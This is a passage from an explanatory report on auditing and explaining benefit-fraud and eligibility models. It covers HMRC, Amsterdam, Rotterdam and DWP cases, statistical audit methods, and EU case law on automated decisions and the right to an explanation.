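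A simple explanation helped some claimants to see what had gone wrong. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes Simon Pilbrow, who took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023. HMRC wrote to say it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit. He could tell that the record was wrong because he had flown back to Heathrow, but the letter arrived after the money had stopped, and he still had to prove where he lived. Most claimants probably received the version of the letter for travellers to Europe, which was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions.

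The checks found 9,010 ineligible claims, 38% of the total, and HMRC estimates that the checks saved £60 million. The 59% may include some people who had moved, because HMRC began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

### Amsterdam's readable model

A claimant who can recognise a false travel record still can't see that a model wrongly flags people like her more often than others. Amsterdam looked for this kind of error in Smart Check, its readable model for screening welfare applications. None of its 15 features was nationality, gender or another characteristic protected by discrimination law, so someone reading the model would have found no weight for nationality. The designers knew, however, that other features might be correlated with it.

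The city instead tested what happened to applicants. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
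| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged about 30% more often than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality.

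However, flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. Both results can be true because the groups differed in the share of applications that merited investigation, which the table implies was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports points out that when these shares differ, narrowing the gap between the groups on one measure of fairness widens it on another.

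The city then changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared in tests. From June to August 2023 it used the new model on live applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. The city ended the pilot in November 2023. It dropped the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

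The city had chosen a readable model, but in both rounds it found the bias by comparing outcomes. Those outcomes were investigators' opinions, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were harsher on one group, they would have confirmed some wrong flags on that group.

### Rotterdam's list of features

The code for Rotterdam's fraud model included a script that checked whether the model picked too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed to Braun and colleagues that it never ran this script, but said that similar internal assessments had found bias and led it to suspend the model. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors backed by the government found that some of its data could produce biased results, and that citizens could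 not tell whether it had flagged them.

Once the journalists had the model, they made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as having poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and ran the model on both. People were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the high-risk threshold with poor Dutch. The method resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it covers thousands of people at once, so it shows a pattern that an explanation for one person could not.

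The method also helped to separate causes. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the full training data. When the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the figure for parents of one child was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from features that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

The city had also given the journalists a list of the features and their importance, which is an explanation of the whole model. Age ranked first, with almost three times the influence of the next feature, and younger people got higher scores for fraud risk. The model had learned this link from training data that included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

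The journalists found this gap by examining the training data. They did so because about half of the people in it had a fraud label, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The list did not lead them to the gap, but without the list they might have thought the shortage of young people was a minor flaw. The documents also revealed features that were hard to defend, including caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. The model used a language code of 0 that Rotterdam could not explain, and people with that code were over-represented in the high-risk group.

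### The DWP's statistics

DWP analysts found disparities in the department's model for Universal Credit advances by comparing how often it referred different groups. Their February 2024 analysis found significant disparities for every protected characteristic they examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made the findings public. In *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the charity complains that DWP had earlier reported only that an unpublished analysis raised no "immediate concerns".

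Explanations of individual outputs did not help find the disparities, since DWP does not tell its staff the risk rating. The department also withholds details of the model, so outsiders could see from the analysis that disparities existed but not which features produced them.

When the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found a disparity, it still had to decide what to do about it. DWP says it retrains the model if a fairness assessment identifies disparities. In its later assessment, it also weighed the statistics against the scale of the fraud and the existing safeguards. DWP made 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, so even a small difference in referral rates can affect many people. The Independent Monitoring Authority, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and asked DWP for assurances. It closed the matter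 in August 2026 without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

DWP could collect better evidence from the start of its 2026 trial of a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited by IBTimes UK, only 21% of reviews find a payment error. If the new model raised that figure to 30%, it would be choosing cases better, but 70 of every 100 people it selected would still go through a review that found no error. The overall figure also wouldn't show whether those 70 came mainly from one group.

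### Auditing outcomes for each group

Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether its model's flags are less reliable for claimants over 55 than for younger ones. It picks 400 flagged claims at random from each group, and staff check each one in full against payslips and bank statements. They find that the office had paid 120 of the older claimants (30%) and 80 of the younger ones (20%) correctly, so the model should not have flagged these 200 people.

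The gap of 10 percentage points could be an accident of which claims the office happened to pick. The standard error shows how much the gap would typically vary between random samples of this size:

√[ 0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 400 ] ≈ 0.030

The standard error here is about 3 points. The true gap usually lies within two standard errors of the measured gap, so it is probably between 4 and 16 points. With only 50 claims from each group, the standard error would be almost 9 points, and a measured gap of 10 could easily be chance.

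No single claim shows this gap. If flags on older claimants had been as reliable as flags on younger ones, 80 of the 400 would still have been wrong, and nothing in any file identifies the 40 additional errors. An official could read a perfectly faithful explanation for each of the 800 claims and never suspect a difference between the groups.

An explanation becomes more useful once the audit has found the gap, because the developers then need to know what causes the gap. The explanation can show them which features contribute most to the wrong flags on older claimants, so they can remove or change those features and rerun the model. Developers outside government have found faults in a similar way, by reading the models of New York's electricity grid and the explanations of the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

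If a full check takes two hours, an audit of 800 cases takes 1,600 hours, roughly a year's work for one official. The office also has to know which group each person belongs to, which can be difficult if it does not record the relevant characteristic.

An audit will also miss differences between groups that nobody thought to compare. When Amsterdam reduced the gap by nationality, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. A good result also doesn't last indefinitely. In Amsterdam, the bias changed direction in live use. An office needs to repeat the audit after it retrains the model and again once real applications arrive.

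Another weakness of the worked audit is that it looks only at flagged claims. In Amsterdam, among applicants who did not merit investigation, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. An audit of flagged claims alone would have made the model appear to treat Dutch applicants worse, because flags on them were wrong more often. To calculate the 44% and 26%, an auditor must also know how many unflagged applicants did not merit investigation.

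### Random checks of unflagged claims

An office can estimate how many overpayments a model misses by checking some of the claims the model did not flag. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims. Staff check 400 of the other 9,000 at random and find overpayments in 20, or 5%. The model would have missed about 450 overpayments in total, and allowing for chance, the number is probably between 260 and 640.

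Random checks also provide better training data, because a model trained only on cases someone already suspected has little chance to learn what an ordinary claim looks like. In Rotterdam, the random sample showed how much the training cases differed from the ordinary population. Many of the cases outside that sample had come from tips and targeted investigations.

The main drawback is that checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. In this example, staff would request documents from 380 claimants with correct payments to find 20 who were overpaid. The office can reduce this burden by using records it already holds and by continuing to pay people while it checks.

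Random checks are also poor at finding rare faults. If an error affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 400 has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one example. HMRC's problem with the Northern Irish border might have gone unnoticed in a small national sample, since only about 800 of its 23,794 enquiries involved people living in Northern Ireland. A separate sample for that region would have been much more likely to reveal the problem.

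### Checking the source data

HMRC's payroll check shows how much an independent record can help find errors. After bringing back a simplified version of the check, HMRC automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025, 22% of those it had suspended. If it had run the same check before suspending the payments, those families would not have lost any.

The check worked because employers' payroll returns do not depend on airline records, whereas another copy of the travel data would have contained the same errors.

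PAYE records can't settle every case, because they have no entries for self-employed people and someone who has moved abroad may still be on a British payroll. HMRC's experienced staff therefore looked for international employers, company directorships and gaps in pay. The department thought temporary staff could not do the work for this reason. The National Audit Office criticises HMRC for dropping the initial check without assessing what this would mean for claimants.

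Careful checking can also be slow. When HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, it did the payroll check first, added ferry and rail data, and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. A separate team checked how staff handled every case. At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week, compared with 5,240 in the busiest week of October 2025.

### Planted errors

An office can also measure how often its staff catch errors by adding old, fully checked claims with deliberately wrong flags to their ordinary work. If officials reject 30 of 50 such flags, they have caught 60% of the errors, although with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

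The office could test whether explanations help its staff by showing them to only some officials. It should also plant some correct flags and count how many officials reject. Published results from benefits offices are hard to find, so the case for planted errors is based on this reasoning, not on a record of success.

DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) describes a mixture of high-risk and control-group referrals, in which planted claims would be hard to spot. The control-group claims can't replace planted ones, because nobody knows in advance which control-group claims are correct.

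Planted errors can test the data as well as the staff. HMRC could have included in the match a few hundred volunteers who lived in the UK, some of whom had cancelled a flight or returned from a holiday by ferry. Each volunteer marked "absent" would have shown HMRC an error before it stopped anyone's benefit.

These claims take time to prepare, and officials spend time on them. Staff may also resent a secret test, particularly if managers use the results to discipline individuals. The greatest limitation is that people can plant only the errors they have thought of. For example, an office that had never considered the Irish land border would not have recruited a volunteer who crossed it.

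### Judging the case before seeing the output

Officials can also judge a claim before they see the model's output. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide each case separately. If they agree, their decision stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

The researchers simulated this procedure using data from earlier experiments in which some people had judged cases unaided. They formed every possible pair of those people and calculated how often the procedure would have reached the right answer. They then compared this with how often people were right when they saw the AI's advice. The participants included dermatologists, colonoscopy specialists and online workers, but none took part as civil servants.

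Four of the ten datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The procedure was more accurate than 11 of these versions, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. The last three all came from the dataset on fake hotel reviews, where a second opinion adds little because people judging the reviews on their own do little better than guessing.

Fifteen of the 16 comparisons involved online reviews of beer, books or hotels, so the 11 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. The other comparison involved dermatologists judging possible skin cancers, which is closer to professional casework. Explanations did not make the dermatologists more accurate than plain advice did, but the procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

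The procedure is a poor way to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the other person and of the model. When the model is right, the procedure fails only if both people are wrong, so it succeeds 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²). When the model is wrong, both people have to be right, so it succeeds only 64% of the time (0.8²), compared with 80% for one person working alone.

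The real data show the same pattern. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure did about 10 percentage points better than plain advice when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when it was wrong. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice after making up their own minds. Berger and colleagues recommend the procedure because it gets more decisions right overall, but it would catch fewer of the model's errors.

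The procedure also needs more staff, because another person is required each time the first person and the AI disagree. They disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest giving these cases to the most experienced staff. That makes sense, because people gained more from the procedure when the second person was a strong performer, and did worse than with ordinary advice when the second person was weak.

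A benefits office would have to adapt the procedure, because officials who receive only flagged claims already know what the model concluded. The office could hide the model's conclusion by mixing in unflagged claims, as DWP does. When an official and the model disagree, the colleague who decides between them could obtain the missing document rather than give another opinion on the same file.

Even then, the procedure might miss the error in the woman's claim. An official who saw the two conflicting incomes could easily conclude, without help from the model, that the office had overpaid her. The official and the model would then agree, so nobody would ask for a second opinion.

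## Does explaining an output justify a decision?

An official needs different reasons to refuse the woman's claim than to open her file. In the earlier feature attribution, the income mismatch added 0.30 to her score and the recent move added 0.20. Both figures describe causes of the output. Suppose the scheme pays only people who earn less than £1,800 a month. To refuse her claim lawfully, the official needs that rule, a finding about what she earned, evidence for the finding, such as a payslip, and her answer to it, none of which the attribution provides.

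Together they make up a justification: reasons, grounded in law and evidence, that show the public body was entitled to make the decision.

### Four combinations

The second claimant has the same data on record as the woman. He really does earn the recorded £2,100, but her figure is a typing error. The office could refuse either of them with or without an explanation of the score.

| | Official has a faithful explanation | Official has no explanation |
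|---|---|---|
| Refusal is justified | She sees the shares of 0.30 and 0.20, gets the man's payslip for £2,100, hears his answer and applies the income limit. | She never sees the score, but gets the same payslip, hears the same answer and applies the same limit. |
| Refusal is not justified | She sees the same shares and refuses the woman without asking for a payslip. | She refuses the woman because "the system flagged the claim". |

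The explanation is the same for both people, so it can't show the official which of the two refusals she could defend.

In French university admissions, staff could explain some decisions but not justify them. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe how the national admissions platform that France had until 2018 often used lotteries to choose between equally good candidates for popular courses. The draw fully explained why a candidate was rejected, but in December 2017 France's highest administrative court stressed that the lotteries had no legal basis.

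DWP officials could be in the opposite position. They never see the model's risk rating, but they can still justify a refusal by pointing to the claim, the rules and the claimant's answers.

### Arguments for demanding a justification

Henin and Le Métayer, as summarised by Tajouri and colleagues, argue that explanations and justifications differ in kind. An explanation gives a person knowledge about a system and draws only on that system. Justifying an outcome means judging whether it is good, which requires a standard from outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. On this view, explaining a model in more detail can't justify its output.

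In an example that Tajouri and colleagues base on this work, a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of his income, citing a credit policy based on national regulation. The applicant replies that he has just found a permanent job. The two sides can now argue about what the rule requires and whether the lender has applied it to the right facts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds that people can contest a rule, an input or an authority only if the decision-maker recorded it.

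Unlike Henin and Le Métayer, Tajouri and colleagues think a justification can succeed without an outside standard, provided it gives the affected person reasons she can reasonably accept. But they also give an example of how this could go wrong, in which a company rejects job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Many people would accept that reason, although it could hide discrimination. A public body should therefore keep the outside standard. Whether the woman accepts her refusal matters to her and to the office, but it doesn't show whether she earned more than £1,800.

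Malgieri (2021), in *“Just” Algorithms*, asks the organisation that uses a system to justify the whole system, with a statement proving in practical terms that it is not unfair, discriminatory, obscure or unlawful. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argue that a high-risk system should be justified before anyone uses it, because regulators have mostly reacted afterwards. A benefits office that had to write such a statement would need to defend its training target and its error rates for each group. But the office could have an excellent statement and still refuse the woman because of a false income record, so she also needs a justification of her own refusal.

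According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that an explanation supports a challenge only when people compare it with their own intuitions. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. This may describe the model accurately, and the pattern may even be real, perhaps because richer people ask for more, but it makes no sense as a reason to refuse someone who asked for less.

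Intuition can also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a very high income may legitimately count against a borrower if it tends to come from unstable self-employment. A strange explanation is therefore a good reason for an official to ask the developers to justify the pattern, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

### Officials also rationalise

Demanding more of a model than of the officials it assists may seem unfair, because people often decide first and find reasons later, and public bodies can be as opaque as neural networks. In the French case, Tajouri and colleagues report that a university department can receive 500 to 1,000 appeals a year. Rejected applicants mostly get standard replies, and universities frequently conceal the real reasons. One head of a psychology department admitted that selecting on grades rather than motivation was more practical and protected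 staff better.

However, a decision needs the same kind of justification whether it rests on a person's judgement or a model's output, and that justification doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. A tribunal can check the payslip against the income limit, whatever first made the official suspicious. If the payslip shows £1,200, which is under the limit, the refusal fails even if the official honestly believed in it. A reason she thought of afterwards can still be good if the payslip shows £2,100, which is over the limit.

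Hidden motives matter more across many cases than in a single case. An official who asks for payslips only from people she distrusts could justify every refusal and still treat claimants unequally. A model that selects claims for checking could do the same on a larger scale. A tribunal that sees one refusal at a time would have trouble noticing the unequal treatment, whether it came from the official or the model.

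### A prediction as a reason

A bank can't know whether an applicant will repay, so it must rely on a prediction. If it approves people only when their chance of repayment is above some threshold, a well-supported low score is a genuine reason to refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this. In their terms, a bank that sets a threshold accepts some risk of being wrong, and a refusal can be correct by that standard even if the applicant would have repaid.

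The woman's claim is different because the rule concerns her past earnings, which a document can show. The score is at best indirect evidence of them, and an office that refused people on their scores alone would make many mistakes it could have avoided by asking for payslips.

Even when a prediction is a proper reason for a decision, other evidence can defeat it. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of such evidence. The simplest shows that a feature value is wrong. Once the woman proves what she earns, the model's score falls below the threshold, and an office that trusts the model has to accept the correction. Another kind is about something the model ignores, such as her letter about her new hours. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering extra evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the predictions are ideal both with and without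 it. Real models' predictions aren't ideal, but the result still means that an office that wants to ignore the letter has to justify doing so.

The remaining kind, predictive multiplicity, is evidence that equally good models disagree. Suppose developers train 100 models on the same data and vary only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. All 100 perform about equally well, but 70 flag the woman's claim and 30 don't. If claims like hers deserve a flag, 30 models are wrong, and if they don't, 70 are. For a model picked at random from the 100,

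chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that flag, share that do not)

which here is at least 30%. An attribution for the one model that the office happened to choose would reveal nothing of this. "Error" here means departing from what the recorded features support, so all 100 models could agree and still be wrong about her pay.

The general pattern behind a prediction also needs support before the prediction can count against anyone. *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that organisations must show that the correlations they use are meaningful and unbiased. For the move's share of 0.20, the office would have to show that moving house is associated with overpayment, and that the pattern doesn't just reflect whom officials investigated in the past.

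### Investigating and refusing

Most benefit models only choose claims for review, and an office generally needs little justification for asking a question. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) similarly distinguish the evidence a person needs to trigger a review of a decision from the stronger evidence she needs to overturn it. An office could apply the same two standards to itself. A score of 0.60 may be enough to trigger a check of the woman's claim, but the office needs much stronger evidence to refuse it.

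The distinction holds only if the check does the claimant little harm. HMRC also described its Child Benefit letters as enquiries, but it stopped payments before it received answers. Suspending payments during a review is itself a decision that an office should be able to justify, and a month without benefit can harm a low earner as much as a refusal.

The office must also justify how it selects people, even if each check is harmless. If it reviews one group far more often without good grounds, the group as a whole has a complaint, even though each member may not have much of one. Malgieri's statement about the whole system suits this problem better than a separate justification for each letter.

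### Checking official reasons against the rules

A computer can test part of a justification. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that compares the reasons in benefit notices with the rules of CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. The system does not examine how the agency reached its decision, so it works the same way whether the agency used a model, a fixed set of rules or a caseworker.

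The language model o1 translates each provision of the state's manual into a logical rule, then translates the agency's stated reason into the same form. The researchers add the facts of the case, and a program called a solver checks whether the rules, the reason, the facts and the outcome are consistent. If they aren't, it lists the provisions that conflict.

One case involved a man in San Diego who lived alone. The county had stopped his food assistance because his income was too high. His wages of $728.11 a month and unemployment payments of $1,950.30 came to $2,678.41, and the limit was $2,082. The encoded rule was

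gross income > limit for household size → not eligible

The county's reason passed because it matched the rule and the figures. The researchers then changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason the same. The solver found the contradiction and identified the provision on income limits.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also tested the system on 50 cases from published appeal decisions, each in its original and reversed form. It classified about 98% correctly but was less accurate at identifying which provisions were at fault. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses the right provision or names irrelevant ones, it scored 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income. They report that it consistently included the expected provision. If it always did so in the income cases, that score would mean that only about a third of the provisions it named were right.

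The test was also easy in one respect, because few real notices tell people that they earn too much and therefore qualify. Faulty notices are more likely to cite the wrong limit or leave out an exception, and the researchers did not test the system on those errors.

A simple rule can omit facts that might affect a decision, as the San Diego case shows. At his hearing, the man said that his unemployment payments might end that month. This could have mattered, because California tells counties to count only income that a recipient can reasonably expect to receive. The hearing decision went against him. The encoded rule only compares an income with a limit, so it can't take his answer into account. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that they can't fully capture discretion and exceptions in logical rules.

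The system also depends on the facts it receives. If an office ran it on the woman's refusal with the payroll figure of £2,100, the reason would pass, because £2,100 is above £1,800. A failed check would show that the stated reason was inadequate, but not whether she qualified. A tool like this could still help an office avoid sending badly reasoned letters, as long as nobody treated a pass as proof that the facts were correct.

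### Counterfactuals as grounds for appeal

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would also help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote examined this idea in August 2026 and were mostly pessimistic.

They think counterfactuals work best against discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she has strong grounds for demanding a review, even if other changes would also have got her one. But software usually looks for the smallest change, which may be an extra year of experience. An employer that wants to hide discrimination could also choose which counterfactual to give her.

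Giving people every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical. Changing both a Black woman's race and her sex might have reversed her rejection even though changing either alone would not, so the software has to test combinations. With *k* yes-or-no characteristics that the decision-maker is not allowed to use, there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to change one or more of them, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

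Counterfactuals are also poorly suited to finding data errors. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the mistake if the counterfactual gave a ratio that she already met, but it might just as easily be about something else. Huang and Grote recommend showing her the record and asking if it is right. The same question would have exposed the woman's false income.

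Freiesleben and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the woman would have escaped a flag if her income mismatch had been £10 smaller. It may be right to treat the two claims differently even if she feels they deserve the same treatment, because a legal limit has to fall somewhere, as it does between loan applicants aged 17 and 18. If the model is wrong to separate the claims, its mistake may be failing to flag the other one. They prove similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the output hardly ever changes. Even when a reader's intuition is correct, a conflict with these explanations shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case.

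The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision and deliberately leave discrimination aside. Huang and Grote ask only what should trigger a review, and find counterfactuals most useful in cases of discrimination. A counterfactual that exposes reliance on race can justify a review, but one about a £10 difference usually can't meet the higher standard for overturning a decision.

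Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from a caseworker who knows the model and the law. The limit is needed because repeated queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They admit that such help costs money, which makes counterfactuals much less appealing as a cheap remedy.

Their analysis assumes that the system decides alone. In a benefits office, a counterfactual about the score would explain why the woman's claim went to an official, but she would be appealing against the official's refusal. The tribunal would want to know what she earned, and it would hardly help to learn that she would have scored 0.30 without the house move.

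### Software that writes the official reasons

An agency can also produce a proper-looking justification for every decision while its software limits what officials can write. Talbert (2026) makes this argument in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* about the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which the US Social Security Administration requires examiners to use when they first assess a disability claim.

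eCAT takes the examiner through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, using a series of screens and required fields. From the answers, it generates a standard document called the Disability Determination Explanation. This becomes the agency's official explanation, and judges read it if the claimant appeals.

eCAT does not change the legal test, but it controls the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each step. In one update, the agency changed the software, but not the regulation, so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use a particular medical-vocational rule to decide a claim.

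Talbert worries that if the software blocks a line of reasoning that the law allows, the official document will not contain it. A judge would see an orderly set of reasons and could not tell whether the examiner had rejected the missing argument or had never been able to make it.

His opinion article doesn't identify any claimant who lost a benefit because of eCAT. The update he cites may have prevented mistakes, since it stopped examiners from using a rule by accident. Fixed steps can also remind a tired examiner to address something she would have forgotten. His other example is more troubling. US immigration authorities removed the option to recommend release from their risk-assessment software, and one study he cites estimated that this halved releases.

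Talbert wants agencies to publish the design features that control officials' reasoning, and to consult the public before making changes that substantially affect that reasoning. An agency could also give examiners a free-text field for arguments that fit none of the options, and include that text in the official document. If many examiners used the field for the same argument, the agency would know that the software lacked an option they needed.

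### Errors that only one of them exposes

The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people who want to contest a decision need to understand why it is correct, and that this helps them more than seeing how the algorithm works. This is true for the woman, because an official who has to justify the refusal must find evidence of her earnings and ask for her response, and either step could reveal the typing error. She could also mention the letter about her new hours, which no explanation of the score would include.

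The requirement does little good if the official can meet it by copying the payroll figure into a template. The office has to decide what counts as adequate evidence, and a figure the claimant disputes should not count until someone has checked it against another source.

Other errors don't undermine the justification for any decision. Suppose the model gives extra points to foreign nationals, and officials check each flagged claim carefully. They refuse only people who earned too much, so every refusal would be upheld on appeal. The people they clear have no refusal to challenge, and nobody has to justify leaving the other claims unchecked, even if they contain many overpayments.

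If an explanation showed the man with the undeclared £2,100 that the model would not have flagged him under another nationality, it would reveal a fault in the selection, even though his payslip proved that the refusal was correct.

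## Which explanations does the law require, and can they expose mistakes?

Whether the man would receive such an explanation depends on where he lives and how large a part an official played in the decision. EU law gives people a firm right to an explanation when software alone makes a decision about them, and a newer, less certain right when an official decides with software's help. The UK relies mostly on an older duty to give reasons for the decision, not to explain the model.

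### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. It must also give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request.

An organisation could avoid these rules if one body produced the score and another made the decision. The EU's highest court considered this problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it lacks the information.

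The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

Suppose the woman's benefits office were in an EU country. If officials cut the benefit on almost every flagged claim without looking further, she could argue that the score had decided her case. Her argument would be much weaker if they asked for payslips and cleared 40 of every 100. A court would need to know what officials did with the score, because they might also have refused almost every flagged claim after checking each one and finding that the model was usually right. The *SCHUFA* reasoning also fits less well when an office runs its own model, since the office already holds the information an outside lender would lack.

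Under the ruling, a national law that authorises automated decisions must also require sound statistical methods, steps to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies, and protection against discrimination. Under such a law, an office would have to check for higher error rates in one group even if no claimant asked for an explanation. The claimant must be able to give her view, challenge the decision and have a person review it.

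### What the explanation has to contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court saw clear signs that what the agency had told her was false, since it implied that her credit was very good.

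An expert appointed by that court thought the woman needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check this information.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if its model is complicated, the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The court added that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which says how far different data would have changed the result, but it left that judgement to the Austrian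 court.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear account of a surrogate model would not meet that requirement if the real model used different features. The agency must also explain why its real assessment differed from the result it gave the customer.

Such an explanation could show the woman in the shop that the model gave too much weight to her two moves. A list of the data it used could show her that her letter about the new hours was missing. Neither would necessarily reveal that the income of £2,100 was false. According to the CJEU, checking the accuracy of personal data falls under a separate part of the same article, the general right to see one's data. She should therefore ask for both the explanation and her data.

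The ruling is less useful for finding the other two kinds of error. The "principles" of a score might include what the score predicts, but the court did not mention training data or targets. An explanation of one score can't reveal unequal error rates, although a counterfactual might show that the model uses nationality directly.

An organisation can no longer refuse simply by citing a trade secret. It must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so a judge could examine a list of scores like the one the expert wanted, even if the customer never saw it.

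### Passenger screening and self-learning systems

The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) deals with software that selects people for officials to examine, much as a benefits model does. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit. The unit compares the data with lists of wanted people and with criteria it has set in advance, to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review every match before passing it to the police or another authority.

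In 2018 and 2019, the reviewers found that at least five out of six people matched by the software had been matched wrongly. Reviewers can evidently reject many wrong outputs, but this figure is not an error-detection rate because it leaves out any wrong matches they accepted. The CJEU held that the suitability of the whole system essentially depends on this review working properly.

It then set out what different people must be able to see. The last column of the table, which is inferred from the ruling and not part of it, relates this to the five kinds of error.

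| Who | What they must be able to see or understand | Errors this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who review matches | Clear, objective criteria for checking each match and whether the screening discriminates | Wrong input data, a relevant fact left out |
| The passenger, before going to court | How the criteria and programs work, though not necessarily the criteria themselves | Few directly, but enough to decide whether to sue |
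| The court and, unless state security is at risk, the passenger | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operates | Wrong input data, a relevant fact left out, too much weight on one feature |
| The unit's data protection officer and the national supervisor | The criteria and databases | Higher error rates for one group |

The criteria must also take account of circumstances that point towards innocence, and the unit must review the criteria regularly to reduce false matches. A benefits office that followed the same approach would have to consider whether its model had any feature that could count in a claimant's favour, such as a letter reporting new hours.

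Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the CJEU ruled out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Human review could then become pointless, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy in court.

Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. Rotterdam's model did not change itself between training runs, so it would arguably have passed the first test. The argument about opacity is harder to answer, because nobody could follow the model's 500 trees. That argument is much weaker against the French family-benefits model, whose weights are public.

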